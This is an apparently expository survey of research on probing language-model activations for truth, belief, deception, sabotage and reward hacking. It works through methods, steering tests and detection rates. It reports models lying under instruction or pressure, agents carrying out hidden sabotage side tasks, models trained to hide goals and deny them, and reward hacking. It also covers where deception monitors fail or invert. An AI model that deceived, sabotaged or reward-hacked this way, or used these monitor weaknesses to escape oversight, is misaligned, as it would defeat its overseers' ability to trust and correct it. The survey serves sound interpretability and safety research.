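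When Boxo and colleagues removed the best direction for detecting deception and trained a new probe, it often still worked. It took about 20 rounds to reduce accuracy to chance on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly 100 on the largest Qwen and the larger DeepSeek model. They conclude that the models have many directions related to deception, and that larger models have more.

The number of directions doesn't measure how many kinds of deception there are, because some directions may be copies of one signal, as in Jiang's example of a value written twice, and others may be correlates, such as a hesitant tone or the weaker evidence for a wrong answer. The number also depends on how researchers fit the probe, even on the same data. In the earlier worked example, the positives were (3,1) and (5,3) and the negatives were (1,1) and (1,3). The difference of means was (3,0). Erasing that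 direction leaves only the second numbers, which are 1 and 3 in both groups, so one round is enough. The covariance-corrected weights were (12,−6). After erasing that direction, the scores along the perpendicular direction (1,2) are 5 and 11 for the positives and 3 and 7 for the negatives. The positive still scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75, so a second round has more to remove.

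Two teams can find quite different directions for deception in the same model, and both probes may work. If a developer erases one of those directions and its probe stops detecting deception, other probes may still detect it. A claim about a deception direction should therefore name the fitting method, along with the details that Lee and colleagues ask for.

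## Truth probes and whether they show what a model believes

A truth probe uses a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true, and researchers often describe a successful probe's output as the model's belief. This is a stronger claim than saying that truth can be decoded from the activations, because a belief also affects behavior. A person who believes it is raining will take an umbrella and disagree with anyone who calls the day dry. The signal a probe finds can match the facts in a test set without affecting what the model says or does.

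### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out the conditions an internal signal must meet to reasonably be called a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of inferring beliefs from behaviour work badly on language models. To find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely, an economist can have them choose between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second happens. A language model can't collect the dollar, and it's unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

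Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a language model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict the next word. They reply that a system's training goal doesn't determine how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many areas. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. Whether any model does so is an empirical question, and they accept that the answer may be no.

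One proposal sets four conditions for treating a signal inside a model as a belief, and a signal can meet them to varying degrees. One condition, accuracy, requires the probe's readings to match the facts on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because beliefs can only explain a model's success if most of them are true. Another, coherence, requires the readings to be consistent with logic and meaning. If the probe rates "Paris is in France" as true, it should rate "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".

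Uniformity requires that the same method of reading truth from activations work across subjects. A direction that marks truth for cities and falsehood for numbers would fail, because nobody would know which it marked in a new subject. Finally, use requires that the model rely on the signal when producing its output. Suppose a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should choose the umbrella less often.

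Most probing studies measure only accuracy, which Herrmann and Levinstein consider insufficient to show belief. Researchers can only label settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. They can't label claims like "humans have free will" or "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", so high accuracy on settled facts doesn't show which property the probe would track on those claims.

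### Evidence for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark made the best-known early case that models represent truth along a direction. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on statements so simple that the models very likely knew which were true. Each dataset used one template and covered one topic, such as which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means in English, or which of two numbers is larger. Some datasets negated these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or".

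Probes often worked on topics they were not trained on. On the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy, for every fitting method tested. The two kinds of statement have little in common apart from being true or false, so this is fairly good evidence of uniformity across topics.

The truth probes must detect more than how probable a statement is as text. True statements are usually more probable, and for the Spanish translations, the correlation between truth and the probability that the largest model gave the text was 0.95. Negation reverses this relation. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false, and for negated translations the correlation was −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text,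 and it did worse than chance on datasets where true statements were less probable than false ones.

To test for use, they showed the model a few statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a new statement about a Spanish word. They shifted the activations at the end of that statement along the probe's direction and measured

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus the average probability of "FALSE". D_false and D_true come from false and true statements without any shift, and D_shifted from false statements with it. An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did real true ones. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

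| Training data for the direction | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" together | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 |

A direction learned from statements about cities can make the model mislabel statements about Spanish vocabulary, which is evidence for both use and uniformity. The last row weakens this evidence, because a difference of means between likely and unlikely text, which makes a poor truth probe, changed the model's labels almost as much as the directions learned from true and false statements. This may be because truth and probability are strongly correlated on the Spanish statements, but Marks and Tegmark leave the question open. They were also surprised that adding "smaller than" statements made the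 probes more accurate on the translations but made their directions less effective at changing the model's labels.

The test is also narrow, because it only asks the model to label statements as true or false. A belief should also affect tasks that don't mention truth, such as deciding whether to take an umbrella. Herrmann and Levinstein count the experiment as evidence that the model uses the representation, but they note that nobody has a comprehensive test because little is known about how models turn beliefs into text.

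### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a probe without labels. Labels record what people think is true, so they don't help reveal what a model knows and people don't. The method relies on coherence instead. "Yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and a probe can learn from that constraint alone.

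Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, x+ with the answer "yes" and x− with the answer "no". The researchers save the model's activations for both. They subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" text and the average "no" activation from every "no" text, so that the probe can't just detect which word was there. The probe then gives each text a probability p of being true, and training looks for the weights that minimise the average of

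[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe that always answered 0.5 would avoid this penalty, so the second term penalises a probe unless it gives one of the two texts a probability near 0. If the probe assigns 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it assigns 0.5 to both, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Assigning 1 to either answer and 0 to the other gives a loss of 0, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy for whichever choice scored better.

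Across ten datasets and five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The answers of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while the method's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. One would hope for this result from a probe that reads beliefs, because the method stayed accurate when the model's answers got worse. However, the misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

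A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. A probe can reach zero loss even if its output depends only on an arbitrary yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. If h is 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't, the probe can output p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two outputs is always 0.

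This proof shows that such probes exist in principle, but not that they can be linear or that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word perfectly.

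Another experiment used opinions, which occur in real data, unlike randomly added words such as "banana". The prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Instruction-trained models were less affected, and a clear effect required repeating the opinion several times. In a topic-classification task where the prompt only implied Alice's view, nearly half of the probes still learned that view for the texts it affected.

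Simpler methods that look for the largest source of variation among the activations behaved much like contrast-consistent search, although they have no consistency term. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within a pair, which is between the words "yes" and "no", but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

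The method still did well with ordinary prompts, so truth may often be the most prominent feature. But someone who uses the method on questions without known answers can't tell whether truth is the most prominent feature there. A better loss function might not help either, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, many other properties are as coherent as truth, including being true in some other possible world and being what most Westerners believe. A model that can write a character's lines may well represent that character's opinions, which would be coherent and, if the character is well informed, mostly accurate. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing the model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

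### Why truth probes can fail on "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested contrast-consistent search and a probe by Azaria and Mitchell, a small neural network trained on labelled statements. Both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's data contained statements like "Paris is the capital of France" but none with "not". On common facts, their probe's accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negations.

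A small example shows how a probe can get every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. Suppose the statements are about whether a city is in a country, and each activation has only two numbers, (t, 2tp), where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The product tp is 1 whenever the city is in the country, even if the statement denies it. It is therefore 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", though only the first is true.

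For affirmative statements, the true activation is (1, 2) and the false one is (−1, −2), so the difference of means is w = (2, 4). Adding negated statements to the training data makes the average true activation (1, 0) and the average false one (−1, 0), so w becomes (2, 0).

| Statement | Activation | Score with (2, 4) | Score with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
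| Paris is in Spain (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The probe trained only on affirmative statements relies mostly on whether the city and country match, because in its training data a statement is true exactly when they match, and matching has a larger value than truth in the activations. On negated statements, it ranks every false one above every true one, for an AUROC of 0. Testing the probe on new affirmative statements would not reveal this failure.

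The probe inverts only when the activations vary more with the pairing than with truth. Suppose we replace the 2 in (t, 2tp) with any positive number a, which sets how strongly the activations vary with the pairing. Training on affirmative statements then gives w = (2, 2a), and a true negated statement scores 2 − 2a², which is negative only when a is greater than 1.

Real models show a similar pattern across their layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, while those from the middle layers did well.

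They also measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that reverses under negation, like tp in the example, and how much lay along one that doesn't, like t. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.38 and 0.1. At layer 12 both were about 0.33, and in the middle layers the share for the direction that doesn't reverse became larger. In the example, probes should stop inverting when the two shares are equal, which fits these results reasonably well. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles later, and finally aligned.

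In the middle layers of these models, truth probes for simple facts treat a statement and its negation consistently, so a failure on negated statements can mean that the researcher chose too early a layer. Adding negated statements to the training data often helps too, although Azaria and Mitchell's probe still failed after some training on other negated sentences. Negation is also unusually easy to separate from truth, because researchers can simply write "not" into a sentence. Separating truth from common acceptance is harder, because they can't easily produce a large set of truths that nobody accepts.

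### The effect of surrounding text

A belief should change in response to relevant evidence and stay the same otherwise. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether truth-probe readings do the same. Some of their data came from school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or in June. They used the probes to score the proposed answer alone, after relevant premises ("New York is located in the northern hemisphere"), after unrelated premises, and after premises whose letters they had replaced with random characters.

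Relevant premises had the right kind of effect. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, one logistic regression probe gave correct answers an average probability of 0.50 without premises and 0.92 with them, while incorrect answers fell from 0.50 to 0.10. To see whether irrelevant text had less influence, Schouten and colleagues calculated

|change caused by an irrelevant premise| / |change caused by the relevant premise|

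which should be close to 0. For probes trained without any premises, the ratio was between 0.7 and 1.2. Random characters or an unrelated sentence thus moved the reading about as far as real evidence did. Training the probes on examples with premises reduced the ratio to between 0.4 and 0.7, which is still far from 0.

The model's own answers were no better. The ratios for the probabilities it gave to the words "correct" and "incorrect" were 0.96 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises. The probes may therefore be detecting a real instability in the model. That would make them more faithful measurements, but it would also mean the model's beliefs are less stable.

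Schouten and colleagues also tested whether a model uses its representation of truth when it reasons. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they shifted the activations of a premise towards falsehood and then read the answer that depended on it. This lowered the probability of answers that the premise supported and raised the probability of answers it contradicted, as it should if the model draws conclusions from what it represents as true. The largest change was about ten percentage points. This is a better test of belief than changing a "TRUE" label, because the researchers shift one statement and measure the effect on another, although they still measure it with a probe.

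A comparison of two versions of OLMo, an open model, complicates the use of truth probes in conversations. Whether the text affirmed or denied a premise mattered more in the later layers of the instruction-trained version. This suggests that the model tends to take earlier assertions as given, even when they conflict with its own assessment. A high probe score late in a conversation might then mean only that a statement follows from what someone said earlier.

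The direction a probe finds also depends on whether the prompt asks if the statement is correct. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the directions from the two settings were almost at right angles, although different ways of asking the question gave similar directions. Asking also helped some probes generalize. Probes trained on sums with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, did poorly on facts about cities without the question, but their average AUROC was 0.96 with it.

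### General and specific truth directions

If the best direction depends on the topic, layer and wording, models may have no single representation of truth. Ying and colleagues argue that models have several, some of which work for many kinds of statement and some for only one. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and whether an action is ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The success with fiction makes it harder to read beliefs from these probes, because a direction that marks statements about Frodo as true can't be marking only what the model takes to be real.

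The same probes were close to chance at detecting sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. But a single probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them. So when a probe fails to transfer from one kind of data to another, there may still be a general direction that training on one kind didn't find.

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors, which explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. A version that takes account of the test data explained 98%:

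cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·Σw_B) / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, and the result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. For the two probes from the negation example, (2, 4) and (2, 0), the ordinary cosine is 0.45, which suggests some agreement. But on negated statements the first probe scores −6 and 6 where the second scores 2 and −2, so the correlation is −1, which correctly predicts a complete inversion. Probes can therefore give opposite readings despite having similar directions, or agree despite having very different ones, because activations hardly vary along most of the 8,192 dimensions.

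It is less clear whether the jointly trained probe meets the uniformity condition. Suppose a model represents truth about cities as (t, 0) and truth about sums as (0, t), with no signal in common. The probe (1, 1) gives t for both, but only by adding two separate signals. Ying and colleagues consider this a possible explanation of their general direction. A joint probe would be better evidence of a shared signal if it also worked on kinds of statements left out of its training.

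Their steering results fit an added-up probe. They used repeated erasure to isolate general and specific directions in Llama-3.1-8B, then steered the model along them on 1,024 factual questions. Steering along the specific directions raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The effects are small, and the comparison somewhat favours the specific directions because most of them came from factual data, while the general one also had to cover sycophancy. Still, the experiment did not find a single direction that meets both the uniformity and the use conditions.

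Training a model to be an assistant seems to make its truth directions less uniform. In the 70-billion-parameter base model, which hasn't had this training, factual truth probes detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 in the assistant version. Ying and colleagues suggest this change might help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models, but the experiment doesn't test whether one causes the other.

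Probes are also less reliable on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple city facts worked on negations and on pairs of facts, but not on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on these counting claims had an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations held some information about whether the claims were true, but a probe trained on the two-city version reached only 0.57 on them. For sums with three operations, even probes trained on the same kind of sum often did poorly. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer these questions, so the probes may have failed because the models had no correct belief to find.

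Probes for deceptive intent also vary in performance. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the same factual sentences, preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They left out each sentence's last five tokens so that the probe would learn the effect of the instruction and not whether the sentence was true. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the sentences' topic accounted for 2.5%.

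The standard pair of instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten deception datasets. The best single alternative gave 0.721, and choosing the best instructions for each dataset separately gave 0.797. This last figure is somewhat optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the instructions after seeing the results. The largest gain was on a dataset in which models lie under pressure about facts they know. Instructions that described lying under pressure raised the AUROC on that dataset from 0.374 to 0.697. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Models have signals that separate deceptive from honest answers in each setting, but a probe trained in one setting may not find the signal in another.

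### When truth and the expected answer coincide

The standard deception probe had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that a truth probe can invert like this on a model that lies for a much more ordinary reason than the model learning to hide the truth from the probe or no longer representing it.

In its main experiments, the model plays a game in which the prompt gives it a secret number, 0 or 1, which it should tell to an ally while telling a rival the opposite number. In one version, the researcher trained models with rewards. A truthful answer to an ally earned 1 point and a false one lost 1, while a false answer to a rival earned 1.5 and a truthful one lost 2. The model had to reply with a letter from a code that changed every time, so a probe could not succeed just by predicting which letter the model was about to write.

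| Listener | Secret number | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the true number and the expected answer are always the same. A probe trained only on these conversations gets identical labels whether the researcher means "this is true" or "the model should say this", so the data can't determine which of the two it detects. The paper calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the labels are opposites, so a probe that follows the expected answer gets the truth backwards. A probe's AUROCs for truth and for the expected answer must add up to exactly 1 in this case, so 0.006 for truth is the same result as 0.994 for the expected answer.

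The negation example has the same structure. If p is 1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, then tp is the expected answer, and the probe (2, 4) again fails completely on the conversations missing from its training data. The same remedy worked on a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to lie to rivals every time. Probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 at the final layer. Probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000, which shows that the true number was still in the activations.

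The successful probe can't have relied only on the expected answer and the listener's role, because no weighted sum of those two gives the true number in all four rows of the table. But it had twice as many training examples, and the paper includes no comparison with equal numbers. The experiment shows that the truth was still decodable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

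Aliasing doesn't always cause inversion. The probes trained on allies alone identified the true number correctly at earlier layers and inverted only at later ones. Probes that fail on negation show the opposite order. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret number was, the probes trained on allies had AUROCs for truth of 0.815 and 0.969.

A related experiment gave one Llama-3.1-8B model different instructions for deceiving rivals. For one instruction, a newly trained probe and a probe reused from another instruction both scored perfectly on conversations with allies. On the same set of conversations with rivals, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the reused probe had 0.986. A researcher who used only the new probe might have concluded that this instruction made the model hide the truth.

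Several attempts to predict when a probe will invert have failed. On Llama, inversion seemed to depend on how the model came to deceive. AUROC was 0.000 for models that had learned deception from rewards and at least 0.985 for models that followed an instruction to deceive. But the instructed models also deceived less reliably, and the difference disappeared in other model families once the researcher compared models that behaved alike. How often a model lied didn't predict inversion either. Two instructions that both led to lies about 80% of the time gave AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. The model's confidence in its answers also didn't predict inversion.

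The recovered signal is weak evidence of belief, because the prompt states the secret number and the probe may just be detecting a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. The probe trained on both listeners was at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated number was readable by layer 4. This delay suggests that the model computes the answer before the probe can read it. But the models lied less consistently in this version, and three attempts to train one with rewards failed, so nobody has shown the most dramatic result for a truth the model has to infer.

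Steering tests also give reason to doubt that a model uses the direction that best detects truth. In the Gemma model that followed instructions to deceive, the probe trained with both allies and rivals as listeners detected truth better than the probe trained with allies alone. But at the layer tested, steering along the first probe's direction had much less effect on how often the model told rivals the truth.

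A more direct way to test whether probes show beliefs is to use models whose beliefs researchers have established independently. For *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney built 13 such models, each with a hidden belief that contradicted what it said. Cooney confirmed each belief from the model's written reasoning and checked that it carried over to new tasks. Cooney tested two activation probes, along with a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers and another language model that judged the written reasoning.

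Among 31 ordinary models prompted to lie, with up to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, the two probes and the classifier did much worse. Only the judge of written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 82% averaged over lies and honest answers. This was partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

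## Probes for deception, cheating and awareness of being tested

Whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and intends. An actor, a person with an outdated atlas and a swindler can all say the same false thing, but only the swindler is trying to mislead anyone. Researchers can label a statement as true or false by checking the facts, but to label a model's behaviour as deception or cheating, or to say that the model knows it is being tested, they have to assume something about what the model believes and is trying to do.

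### What counts as deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack the labelled examples needed to test whether a deception probe works. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. A poker player, for example, bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Much deceptive behaviour is simpler. A stick insect fools predators with the shape of its body, and a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may only have learned that whining opens the door.

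To distinguish strategic deception from learned behaviour, researchers have to change the situation and see how the behaviour responds. A dog that keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical probably isn't reasoning about the owner's beliefs. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably following a learned rule, regardless of what Alice believes. A single transcript doesn't show which of the two is happening, and a probe that detects rule-following may not detect strategic deception.

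Role-play makes deception even harder to label. Assistants rarely deceive unprompted, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios that encourage it. In one prompt from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also narrated its own posture and adrenaline. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed there was a President to deceive. When they asked the model who was most likely to write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

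A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. A researcher who knows that the model is Gemini would label "I am Qwen" as a lie, though the model may have been sincere. Sometimes what the model says gives reason to doubt the label. When a user asked Gemma 3 27B for a single-letter answer to a virology question and said that the right answer would help build a bioweapon, the model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user probably would not have explained this.

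A language model's actions don't settle such cases either, because its preferences are unclear, as they were with the bets for a dollar. In a plain conversation, the model can act only by making more statements.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the difficulty and find each useful but incomplete. Researchers can look for statements that the model believes to be false, without asking about its intent, but they still have to establish what the model believes. They can take labels from the model's written reasoning, but then they can't tell whether the probe detects deception in general or only deception that the model has spelled out. They can fine-tune a model to hold a known belief, but they have to check that the belief took hold. Agents that use tools offer better evidence because their actions can contradict their words, though real incidents have many possible explanations.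 Finally, Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic ones, but nobody could confirm this without good examples of strategic deception.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained the best-known deception probes on a 70-billion-parameter model that was following instructions to be honest or deceptive. The probes then had to generalise to test scenarios in which the model had a reason to deceive. Haralambiev's *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives their AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999.

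In one test, an insider-trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. The probe separates honest from deceptive answers impressively well, but Smith and colleagues, who include one of the researchers behind the probes, question what this shows. The prompt gives the model an elaborate character to play, and the model may take this as a request to play a deceptive one. If so, the probe was trained on instructed deception and passed a test on something close to it. A similar doubt applies to Boxo and colleagues' work, in which they asked models to argue for wrong answers.

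Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also built a probe from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", by taking the difference between the model's activations at the answers "Yes" and "No". According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), they had to reverse the expected sign of this direction, and they chose to do so based on their results. The probe may still be useful, but if labelled examples are needed to choose its sign, its success is poor evidence that the model recognises its own deception and would say "Yes" if it were candid.

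Even when the labels are sound, a probe with a high AUROC can have a low catch rate if few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests linear probes on records of AI agents working under pressure. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. When the target also included concealment and equivocation, the AUROC was 0.943 and the catch rate at the 2% setting was 35.9%.

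The false positive rate here is per turn, while the catch rate is per run. This matters if a run counts as caught whenever any of its turns crosses the threshold. An innocent run of 20 turns, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, would then set off an alarm with probability

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

which is about as often as the probe caught the guilty runs. To judge a monitor for agents, one needs the false positive rate per run as well.

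The agent in these runs was Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts. The probe therefore measured how GLM represents a record of another model's falsification. This method can screen transcripts with little compute, but it doesn't show whether Gemini represented its own conduct as deceptive.

### Sabotage and lies that the transcript does not reveal

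Hollinsworth and colleagues chose to detect known falsehoods. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if the model had to learn it in training. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts, most of which establish the model's belief through evidence in the conversation. A typical example starts with an honest or dishonest answer, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". All four combinations occur, so a probe can't succeed by detecting only a dishonest first answer or the word "No". Another language model checked the labels and estimated that about 0.7% were wrong.

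They then tested whether probes trained on these data could detect sabotage by agents. In the SHADE-Arena tests, an agent uses software tools to do an ordinary task, and in some runs it also has instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and had the probe score both possible answers. The measure was

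contrast = s(No) − s(Yes)

where a high s means that the probe rates the answer as false. The two versions differ only in the last word, so anything in the context that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out. The method turns the detection of sabotage into a question about truth, because once the agent has started on the side task, "No" is a lie.

The strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on a second set of tests, BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agent's actions as text. The difference was larger at a strict threshold with a false positive rate of 1%. On the biggest Qwen model, the best probe's detection rate for sabotage steps was then 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds on the test data for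 both probes and monitors, so a developer who had to choose a threshold in advance might get a different false positive rate.

The probes may also have had more information than the text monitors, which did not see the agent's system prompt or reasoning. An activation can carry information from anything earlier in the agent's context. But a probe could not have succeeded just by detecting the instruction to sabotage, because the steps before the agent began its side task counted as negatives. The result shows that probes can detect unrequested actions, but because the agents were following instructions, it does not show that probes can detect a model that has decided on sabotage by itself.

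Most of the leading probes were not linear. The simplest design averaged linear probes from up to six layers, and it scored within 0.05 of the others on most of the larger models. On Kimi K3, however, it scored 0.89, while two designs that combine information across layers and tokens scored 0.98.

Other tests concerned lies that a reader couldn't identify from the transcript. One used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often give the government's account. All four probe designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. A Claude model labeled answers "deceptive" if it judged them false, so a model that had simply learned the government's account as fact would get the same label as one that was lying. The models did sometimes answer truthfully, though, so they probably had much of the relevant information.

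To link their probes more firmly to belief, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on eight versions of one Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Seven came from Cooney's study, in which activation probes had done badly. The new probes had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight and just above 0.8 on two. On the last, trained to hold back on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers infer that without the example, this model may not believe it has the goal. They could be right, and a second method of reading activations supports their view, but the same explanation could be given for almost any failed probe, so it needs independent evidence each time.

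A simple baseline did about as well as the most elaborate probe. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this baseline and 0.908 for the probe. The models' lies were therefore detectable, but for the typical model in this group the probe detected them no better than the model's next-word probabilities did.

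### Reward hacking

The kind of cheating that matters for training is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut, such as finding the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grader, without doing the intended task. It is easier to label than deception because researchers can check the record for a copied answer without judging whether the model intended to mislead anyone.

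Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, built by applying the difference-of-means method to activations on simple, artificial coding examples. The resulting direction also responds when models cheat on realistic tasks. The researchers say the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by language models that read the written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in such probes working.

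To find out what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activate it most. One was about computer makers designing processors to do well on speed tests. Another was about an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. These examples make it unlikely that the direction only tracks a quirk of the training code. However, they also show that the direction can activate when a model is only reading about cheating. A monitor based on it might flag an agent that is fixing a security hole in a grader.

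Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open-weight models and three sets of agent tasks. False alarms are much less of a problem at these rates than they are for rare behaviour. But the rates depend on a broad definition of reward hacking. Goodfire's examples include reciting a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem, and recognising that the task is an evaluation. Few people would call recognising an evaluation cheating on its own, and including it means that a probe for reward hacking may partly detect awareness of being tested.

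### Awareness of being tested

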